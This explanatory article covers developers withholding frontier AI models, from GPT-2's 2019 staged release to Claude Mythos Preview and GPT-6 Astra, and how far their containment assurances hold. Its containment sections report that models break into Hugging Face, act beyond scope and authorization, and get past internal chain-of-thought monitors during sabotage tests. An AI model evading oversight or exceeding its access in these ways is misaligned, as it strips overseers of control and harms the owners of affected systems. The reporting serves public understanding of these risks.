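# Public reaction to withheld frontier AI models and the reliability of developers' assurances about containment

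## What it means to hold a model back

A developer withholds an AI model when it decides not to make the finished model, or some of its functions, available to the public. The practice mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, which only a few companies can build. The best-known early case dates from 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of a text generator named GPT-2. Withholding became general news on 7 April 2026, when OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was especially good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and refused to release it. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had called a system too dangerous for the public since GPT-2. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published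 in November, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the newest models could be released safely at all.

After Mills's report, the news outlet The Tennessee Holler asked roughly why a company should get to keep something too dangerous to sell. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* collected that response along with others. Neera Tanden, a former adviser in the Biden White House, argued that companies should not release technology they cannot control. A company that withholds its model does what Tanden asked but also what the Holler objected to. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that he could live with Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview, because he found the security risks credible and thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable tradeoff.

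Whether Willison's trade is worthwhile depends on what the company withholds, from whom, and for how long, and on whether its assurances can be trusted.

### Forms of withholding

Developers have many options between secrecy and full publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges AI systems from 2018 to 2022 along six levels of access. At the closed end, outsiders may not even know that a system exists. The next levels are staged release, hosted access (the model runs on the provider's machines and users see only an interface), access for other people's programs, downloadable models, and full openness, which includes the training data. The step to downloadable models is important because a provider can monitor hosted users and cut them off, but it cannot recall open weights, the model parameters that anyone can download and run.

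OpenAI held back GPT-2 through staged release, publishing smaller versions first. It released a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers set during training) in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that larger versions wrote more reliably coherent text, so OpenAI could study misuse of a smaller one before releasing the next. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. Stages can be based on user groups or functions instead of model size.

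Anthropic staged the release of Mythos Preview by user group. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limit them to cybersecurity work. This is a defender-first release, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does. The programme began with roughly 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic sets the conditions of entry. Five years earlier, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed that a neutral board decide who gets access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing theirs over unflattering findings.

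A developer can also release a model but restrict access to its dangerous functions. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, giving subscribers the model but limiting its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The ability remains in the model, but OpenAI trains it to refuse forbidden requests and uses automatic classifiers to look for abuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round such refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

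Developers can change these barriers from one version to the next. OpenAI tightened the default limits when it released GPT-6.2 in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company admitted the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Anthropic appears to sell one model with two sets of barriers. Mythos.one's unofficial guide *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that the company describes the public Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards.

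Internal use only is a stricter form, in which only the developer uses the model. The models in Mills's report are the current example. Mills wrote that a mathematician on Anthropic's staff used one of them, a research version of Claude, to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Mythos Preview also went through six weeks of internal use before its announcement. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises an idea now under discussion, under which developers would permanently keep their strongest models internal and sell only limited products for business, science and mathematics.

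In the last form, nobody uses the model, not even its developer. The activist Melanie D'Arrigo, also in IBTimes UK's collection, was probably calling for this when she demanded that the companies "pull the plug". Clear examples are hard to find, and the closest are pauses in training. After OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company stopped certain frontier training for two weeks and kept one large run on hold until 28 August. Those pauses interrupted the development of models, which is a smaller sacrifice than locking up a finished one.

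| Case | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February to November 2019 | Smaller versions first |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Selected users first |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Functions switched off for most users |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Planned public release cancelled |
| Unreleased models (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Reported November 2026 | Internal use only |

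Developers worried about what people would do with GPT-2, Mythos Preview and Astra's cyber functions, but Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, traced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra to internal tests of the model's own conduct. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quoted OpenAI's stated reason, that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization". A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks later. The difference in motive matters because withholding a model from customers does not change how it behaves on the company's own machines.

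### Three meanings of containment

A developer that promises to contain a model may mean that it will keep out unauthorised users, prevent theft of the model, or stop the model from acting outside its permitted environment.

Developers keep out unauthorised users mostly through accounts and permissions, but authorised users are the weak point. Solaiman observed that a developer cannot fully monitor whether people share their screens or passwords, although restricting access still creates a barrier. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and Anthropic has to trust the staff of every new partner.

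A model's weights are computer files, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the provider monitoring its use. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI began offering hosted access. The most dangerous copy of a model can be one that was never meant for customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview mentions a "helpful only" version, which the company uses in testing and which has no safeguards for a thief to remove.

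The third meaning applies because current models work as agents: they run programs, use networks and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such a model can do damage without any malicious user. Anthropic was worried enough about this to hold a 24-hour review of the model's own conduct, its first such review, before it gave staff wide use of an early Mythos Preview on 24 February. Anthropic found no reason to stop, but the review missed the most concerning behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that this behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. It emerged over a few weeks of ordinary work. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic regards the final model as much improved.

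An assurance about one of these is no evidence about the other two. A well-behaved model will still work for someone who steals it, and even perfect building security doesn't stop a model from attacking the computers inside or any others it can reach from there. For this reason, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists separate protections, including encryption of the saved model files, isolation of the research environment, and a required test of the model's conduct before internal use.

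The results for Astra were also mixed. It resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and in tests with decoy targets it never tried to break into the surrounding systems, whereas Sol tried in 56% of runs. But Astra was also better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the running notes that monitors read for signs of trouble, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. OpenAI could therefore truthfully report both stronger protection against misuse and less insight into the model. Anthropic's spokesperson made the general point to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

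### Limiting and delaying

Even perfect containment in all three senses covers only the developer's own copy of the model. Other actors can still reach the same capability by building their own model, training one on the outputs of a hosted model (distillation), buying access through an intermediary, or waiting for a competitor to publish. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to actors other than its first developer, by any of these routes or by theft.

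Withholding a model limits the spread of a capability at a given date if fewer actors have the capability on that date than would have had it after a release. If that difference later disappears, withholding only delayed the spread. Both can be true of the same decision, so people can't settle whether withholding "works" without specifying a date.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) estimates the effect of withholding a model by assuming that an actor denied it finds an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance that the actor still has no substitute after *t* years is then e^(−λt), and this chance multiplied by the model's usefulness to the actor gives what a release would have added at that date. The baseline rate for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, is 0.95 a year, which means an average wait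 of a little over a year. At that rate, 62% of them would still lack a substitute after six months, 39% after one year, about 6% after three years and less than 1% after five. The rate is an assumption that nobody has measured, but at any constant rate above zero the share without a substitute falls towards zero, so withholding limits access at first but only delays it in the long run.

The answer also differs by actor and by task. Commey treats opportunistic attackers, who lack the money and skill to look for substitutes, as having a rate near zero, so that withholding a model keeps almost all of its capability from them for as long as it is withheld. That seems to overstate the effect of withholding, because once a competitor publishes comparable open weights, these attackers can use them without having to search for a substitute. A rival model may also fully replace the withheld one for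 finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) but not at all for carrying out an intrusion unaided.

Anthropic has never presented its decision on Mythos Preview as permanent. It says it wants to let ordinary users have models of this class once its safeguards are strong enough to block the worst uses. Logan Graham of Anthropic told Axios at the launch that other companies would release models of similar power in six to 18 months, and in June the company expected many competitors to have them within six to 12. By its own forecasts, the difference will start to shrink between the autumn of 2026 and the autumn of 2027. Critics who say that everyone will eventually have the capability are therefore not contradicting Anthropic, and supporters prove little by pointing out that few had it in May 2026.

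### Five claims inside one assurance

A developer that says "this is too dangerous to release, and we have it under control" seldom spells out everything that the sentence requires. For the public to be safer as a result, five things should hold:

1. The model is as capable as the developer says.
2. Other actors will not soon have the same capability.
3. Somebody will use the time gained for protection.
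4. The developer can control what it keeps.
5. The developer will report its failures, and will keep to its decision when that is costly.

Each rests on a different kind of evidence, and a developer can be right about one and wrong about the next. If a withheld model is weaker than advertised, the public loses a useful product and gains very little safety. Cybersecurity experts were divided on this point after the Mythos announcement, with some seeing a break with earlier models and others an expected step. Much of the evidence on capability also comes from the companies selling the models. In an internal OpenAI test, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts against recently disclosed browser flaws. An outside firm, Irregular, confirmed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, but also found that no model could break a fully protected target.

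The second and third claims depend on each other. A six-month lead is plenty if defenders can repair their systems in three months, but worth much less if they need two years. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and the company said the bottleneck was the human work of verifying each flaw, disclosing it and getting the repair installed.

The first and fourth claims are in tension. The better a model is at breaking into well-defended systems, the stronger the case for keeping it from the public, and the harder it is to trust its containment. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* that a model with advanced cyber skills could cause harm even without a malicious user, and that this danger exists during internal development too. A developer that cites a model's power as a reason to withhold it must also account for that power when describing its containment.

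The fifth claim is about conduct over time, and promises about that are easy to make. A footnote in Anthropic's system card says that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The decision was discretionary, which reflects well on the company's caution in April but also means that the policy would not prevent a reversal. Its spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but "may" does not commit the company to doing so. Employees at the frontier companies told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence the other way. OpenAI cancelled an update to its flagship during a commercial race with Anthropic, and gave a reason that reflected poorly on its product.

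## GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI explained its fears about GPT-2 in February 2019 and published the full model that November. Enough time has passed to compare the warning with what followed.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. Given an opening sentence or two, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more, but it was far from reliable. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, said that a good sample took a few tries, that only about half the samples were reasonable even on familiar topics such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

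The company worried that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, automate abusive or fake posts on social media, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the trained model, training data and training code, and published a much smaller version with a technical paper.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model, and claimed only that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give people more time to discuss the consequences. People often remember OpenAI as calling the model "too dangerous to release", but that phrase is not in the announcement and spread through the press. The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) attributed it to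 the company in the headline, IFLScience did much the same, and Scientific American was still repeating the idea in 2026. OpenAI invited that reading by withholding the model over malicious uses. Still, because it said it was unsure and chose to be careful, a few months without harm count much less against it than they would if it had declared the model dangerous.

### From 8% of the model to all of it

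The announcement gave no timetable, and OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) says that the company revised its position in May and adopted a staged release. OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later revised them to the figures below.

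| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release so far, template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Associated code |

In May, OpenAI explained how it had decided on the second step. It considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human work misuse would still require, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter one. The schedule therefore depended partly on OpenAI's rivals, because waiting would achieve less as they caught up.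 OpenAI also began sharing the two larger models privately with outside researchers.

OpenAI had promised a follow-up six months after the announcement. It published that follow-up, *GPT-2* (2019), on 20 August, six days late. In it, OpenAI named four research partners: Cornell on whether people believe the model's text, the Middlebury Institute on use by extremists, the University of Oregon on bias, and the University of Texas on detection. The company planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the full model's release to 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

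### The argument over the decision

An essay published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the debate over GPT-2 the most attention-grabbing AI governance discussion of 2019. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written a day after the announcement, said that academics who work on language had reacted mostly badly. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models. He reported complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it back to generate hype.

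The first complaint was fair about the algorithm, since GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model that the same team had published months earlier. In *OpenAI*, an article in The Gradient, Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang asked the company to publish everything and added that the model's text was incoherent when read closely. In OpenAI's showcase sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals seem to have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second, and a discovery presented as new turns out to be two centuries old. Zhang saw no sample that a malicious person could use without changes.

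Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to predict a word from a long passage. Researchers score it by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the real text, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with 99 for the previous best model and roughly 1 to 2 for humans. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the improvement was much smaller, from 18.3 to 17.5, though the older model had trained on those articles specifically. Zelikman also thought that long-range coherence mattered little for astroturfing, the faking of popular support. An astroturfer needs thousands of short, varied comments, which GPT-2 could write.

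Howard also argued, in answer to the "nothing special" complaint, that the hard part in the history of technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved at all. That seems right, but it also counts against withholding the model. OpenAI had already shown what a larger model could do and published the paper explaining how, so the announcement itself spread part of the capability.

The charge of hype is harder to test. OpenAI sought attention because it wanted a public discussion, and Zelikman welcomed the hype, arguing that lawmakers do not act without it. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had adopted a staged release for a similar model named Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had picked its samples by hand, and it invited job applications in the same post. But it also published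 its doubts, let outsiders study the full model and then released it for free. Even if OpenAI also wanted publicity, that would not show that its worry was fake.

Zhang's main concern was open research. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as chemical weapons and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as deepfakes. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop has done little damage in thirty years because everybody knows it. Zhang therefore thought OpenAI should have made GPT-2 as familiar to the public as possible. He also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy and that outsiders would be unable to check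 extraordinary claims. He could accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date, which it had not done.

Zelikman replied that fake text would do more harm than fake pictures because people get most of their information through language. He disliked every way of coping with it that he considered. Websites could verify every user, but users would lose their anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trust, but they would end up in echo chambers. They could also write longer and more complicated posts, but this would work only until the models learned to do the same.

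Howard estimated the cost of training a model like GPT-2 to work out whom OpenAI's decision would stop. The previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 processors for a month, or ten rented servers at about $5,300 each. He doubled the total of roughly $50,000 to allow for trial and error. A patient group could instead buy eight processors and spend about $20,000 over ten months. He concluded that withholding the model gave everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, and compared this to the notice that security researchers give before they publish a flaw. But the foreign governments he feared most, those running disinformation campaigns, could easily find $100,000, while the volunteers and small organisations who might build defences often could not. Howard wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should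 release the model.

The remaining defence is that the staged release offered practice and a precedent for handling later models, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. Zelikman called the model "a good toy example" and argued that researchers should practise restraint on low-stakes cases before a high-stakes one arrives. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle such research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use in this case because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

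This is a good argument for rehearsing, but it can justify withholding almost any model. And if the public mistakes a rehearsal for a real alarm, people may be slower to believe the next alarm. Clark and two other signatories of the announcement, Dario and Daniela Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. Clark himself became more cautious, and in 2024 he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still stood by the announcement's advice that governments should monitor AI more systematically.

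### The replication by Gokaslan and Cohen

Other laboratories followed OpenAI's example for a while. By August, more than five groups had told the company they had replicated GPT-2, but none had published the result. Hugging Face decided not to release the large model, and AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator.

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's follow-up, Aaron Gokaslan, 23, and Vanya Cohen, 24, put a full-size copy of GPT-2 online for anyone to download. Both had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, and neither had worked on language models before.

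*OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues replicated GPT-2. They took the published code of Grover, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, and kept most of the settings. OpenAI had not released its training text, so they rebuilt it from the description in OpenAI's paper. They collected web pages from Reddit links with more than three upvotes, kept the English ones, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. They also excluded Wikipedia, because several standard tests draw on it. They converted the text into numbers with the encoder that OpenAI had published with its small models. Their success therefore depended on what others, including OpenAI, had shared.

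Their post and WIRED both put the cost at about $50,000, the estimated value of cloud computing that Google had given them for free. Howard had started from the same figure in February, then doubled it to allow for trial and error. The post's figure is for training the model with their finished code, so it may not include failed attempts.

The copy had similar perplexities to the original on most datasets. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that the copy seemed slightly less powerful based on the published figures, but that nobody had had time to test it properly. The copy was probably an adequate substitute for most purposes, though no one had shown that it was as good for deception.

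Gokaslan and Cohen gave several reasons for publishing. OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to reproduce, and they wanted to show that this was no longer true. Gokaslan told WIRED that a high-school student could probably do it with guidance. They also argued that large language models were the best tools available for detecting text written by such models, so withholding them hindered defenders. OpenAI had just reported that the 774-million-parameter model wrote fake news roughly as well as the full model, and they inferred that their own copy would add little danger. But defenders may then have gained little from the copy too, which slightly weakens the argument about detection.

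They had first tried to consult OpenAI by emailing the GPT-2 paper's lead author, but never heard back. A spokesperson told WIRED that the lead author "gets a lot of email" and that the policy team was monitoring a separate address, which OpenAI had publicised in its blog posts and relied on to coordinate with other researchers.

OpenAI held back its full model for another 75 days after the copy appeared. Brundage said the company was waiting to feel "comfortable" about the consequences. By then the delay could protect only against the very few people who wanted GPT-2 itself and would not use a close imitation.

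According to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), OpenAI never published GPT-2's dataset or, in Gokaslan's words, "any of the training code", although Synced had reported that the November release included all associated code. Researchers instead used the two graduates' version of the dataset. It contributed to Facebook's language model RoBERTa, and people downloaded it about 1.2 million times from Hugging Face in February 2023. Training also became cheaper, and Willison (2024) reported that the smallest GPT-2 model now took 90 minutes and $20 to reproduce.

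### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI used the nine months to collect evidence on whether people believed the model's text, whether software could detect it, and whether anyone was misusing it.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether readers believed articles written with GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI explained in a footnote that a person had generated the samples and periodically chosen which ones readers would see. This is a reasonable imitation of a disinformation campaign, but it means the results reflect the person's choices as well as the model's writing. The experiment also measured whether readers found the articles credible, not whether the articles changed their opinions or votes. Separate research found that articles generated by Grover, another language model, could be more plausible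 than propaganda written by people. OpenAI said these results made it more cautious about releasing models, in the same post in which it released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

OpenAI estimated that a detector of synthetic text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use, but the methods of the time reached only the low to mid-90s. Accuracy was lower still when someone had fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it a little more on a particular kind of text. If 1% of a million articles are synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic articles but also flag 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six of its alarms will be false. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one alarm in eleven will be false.

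In November, OpenAI said that text from larger models was harder to detect, but that training detectors on such text made them more accurate and robust. This supports Cohen's complaint that withholding a model slows the defence against it. OpenAI had partly addressed that complaint in May by publishing about 250,000 samples from each model size, including the withheld one. Outsiders could train detectors on those samples, but they could not fine-tune the full model and test their detectors on its output.

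OpenAI reported no misuse in August, and in November it said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions and no actual cases. The good uses it had found by August included code completion, grammar help and medical question-answering. The company conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Its own detection results are a reason to take that concession seriously, because a successful fake news article would not be recognised as fake.

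### Why the feared harm did not appear

One explanation is that OpenAI exaggerated the danger. GPT-2 was a modest advance on published work, about half of what it wrote was nonsense, and people could already produce misleading text without it. WIRED reported that some researchers derided the warnings for this reason. Another explanation is that OpenAI identified a real danger too early, in a model too weak to cause it. This fits the company's account in November, which said it expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

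Both explanations predict the lack of misuse, so it cannot decide between them. They also conflict less than they seem to. If the model was too weak, the worry about GPT-2 was excessive, even if the worry about text generators in general was sound. OpenAI expressed both worries in its February announcement, when it withheld the full GPT-2 model and predicted that safety concerns would grow over time. The events of 2019 count against the worry about GPT-2 but have little bearing on the general one.

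They do not count heavily even against the first. Until late August the public had nothing larger than the 355-million-parameter model, and it had the 774-million-parameter one for only 11 weeks before OpenAI reported on misuse and released the full model. Criminals and propagandists may need longer than that to adopt a new tool. Solaiman notes that substantial research on the social effects of a release takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. No one knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The staged release may have prevented harm by giving people warning, or there may have been no harm to prevent.

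The replication showed that others could reproduce the full model by August with $50,000 of computing. The delay had therefore mainly held back people without those resources, who were the least likely to run a large disinformation campaign. But the replication relied on a published paper describing GPT-2, most of the code, which another group had published, and a donation of cloud computing that covered the training. Copying a later model may take longer if training costs far more and developers publish less.

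The type of harm also matters. GPT-2 fell into Zhang's category of deceptive technologies, for which public awareness is a defence. Awareness protects much less against a model that breaks into computers, as Anthropic feared Mythos Preview would, because a computer with an unrepaired flaw stays vulnerable even if its owner understands the risk. OpenAI was also deciding whether to publish GPT-2's weights, which is harder to reverse than offering hosted access.

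In 2019, nobody had to ask whether OpenAI could control GPT-2 inside its own offices, because the model did nothing but write text when prompted.

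## Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a warning or an advertisement

OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 depended on how readers would respond to fake text, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's claim about Claude Mythos Preview was easier to test, because outsiders can check whether a software flaw exists and whether an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to do something the computer's owner didn't allow) works. But in April 2026, very few people outside Anthropic and its partners could use the model, so most people had to decide whether to trust the company.

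### The announcement and what outsiders could check

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, said that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

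Anthropic named 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 organisations it did not name. It promised participants up to $100 million in free use, and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

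The announcement described three finds. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, even though automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Developers had repaired all of these flaws before the announcement, so outsiders could study them.

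For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of its report. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. When Anthropic later publishes a report, readers can compute its hash and confirm that the company had written it in April. Until then, the hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious. Scientific American reported that 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired. Anthropic had a good reason to keep those secret, since the details would help attackers. But the public could inspect only a small sample picked by the company, and had to take its word for the thousands of others.

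### Alarm, qualified concern and suspicion

Thomas Friedman, a columnist at the New York Times, put aside a column on the war with Iran to write about the model. He called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign" and wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country could hack any major infrastructure system. His claim went further than Anthropic's own warning of severe consequences. Flaws in widely used software make a break-in easier, but an attacker still has to get into a particular network and past the people defending it.

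Central bankers were worried too. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites Reuters reports that Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the largest banks about the model, and that the governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". German banks consulted the authorities and security experts. Central bankers have to prepare for unlikely disasters, so their concern is better evidence of how much damage a successful attack would do than of how capable the model was.

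Some people admired the decision. Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said it was lucky that a public-spirited company had a model with these abilities. Ingram was less comforted because he expected hostile actors to have one eventually.

The security experts Scientific American interviewed took the model seriously but rejected the worst predictions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors considered it more of the same. He expected it mainly to make it easier for attackers to turn a known flaw into an exploit. Swire also said that security chiefs and vendors have a rational reason to stress the worst case. Martin observed that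 organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity, an observation that also applies to Anthropic.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport made the most detailed case for suspicion. He pointed out that none of the model's abilities was new. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities researchers gave it, and Anthropic had already reported that its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 unknown ones. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a standard benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport considered solid incremental progress. He also cited the researcher Philo Groves, who noticed that the model's much-publicised attack on the Firefox browser worked only with some common protections switched off and built on flaws Opus had found. Newport concluded that people should discount almost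 everything AI companies claim until someone independent has verified it.

He was right that the abilities had developed over time. The benchmark comparison is weaker, because on the same scores the model's failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. A large improvement can look small when scores are already near the maximum.

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus tried to hold both views. He bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say" but credited Anthropic with admirable restraint. He had not used the model. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who did not doubt some of the results but wanted to know how much people had helped the model find the flaws, and under what conditions. Another friend told him that outsiders cannot tell real concern from fear used as marketing, which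 Marcus took as an argument for government oversight.

Another explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everybody. *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts*, an online summary, says the Financial Times reported that computing shortages were delaying a wider release. This evidence is thin and second-hand, though the model's high price is consistent with a shortage. A shortage could explain why few customers got access. It explains less well why Anthropic limited those customers to security work, since a company short only of computing power could have sold what it had to the highest bidders for any purpose. Anthropic could also have restricted access for both security and computing reasons.

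### The simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had early access to the model and ran its own experiments. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links many steps across several machines. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

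Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI found that the model was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

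The network was also an easy target. It had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that are common in real companies, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. Martin compared this to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once somebody had given it network access. It said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This falls far short of Friedman's prediction, but many real organisations have weak defences.

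AISI also tested Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system. The model failed, though it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part. A month later AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

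Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes the difference to two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April. Testers used the early version for some of the first comparisons, while AISI's May results came from the stronger one. AISI's well-known result of 3 in 10 therefore probably understates the partners' model. The early version was very close in ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a generally available model that did about as well in AISI's tests. This helps explain why people thought Mythos Preview was nothing special.

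### Writing exploits and finding flaws

Anthropic claimed a leap both in finding flaws and in exploiting them, and the evidence for the two is very different.

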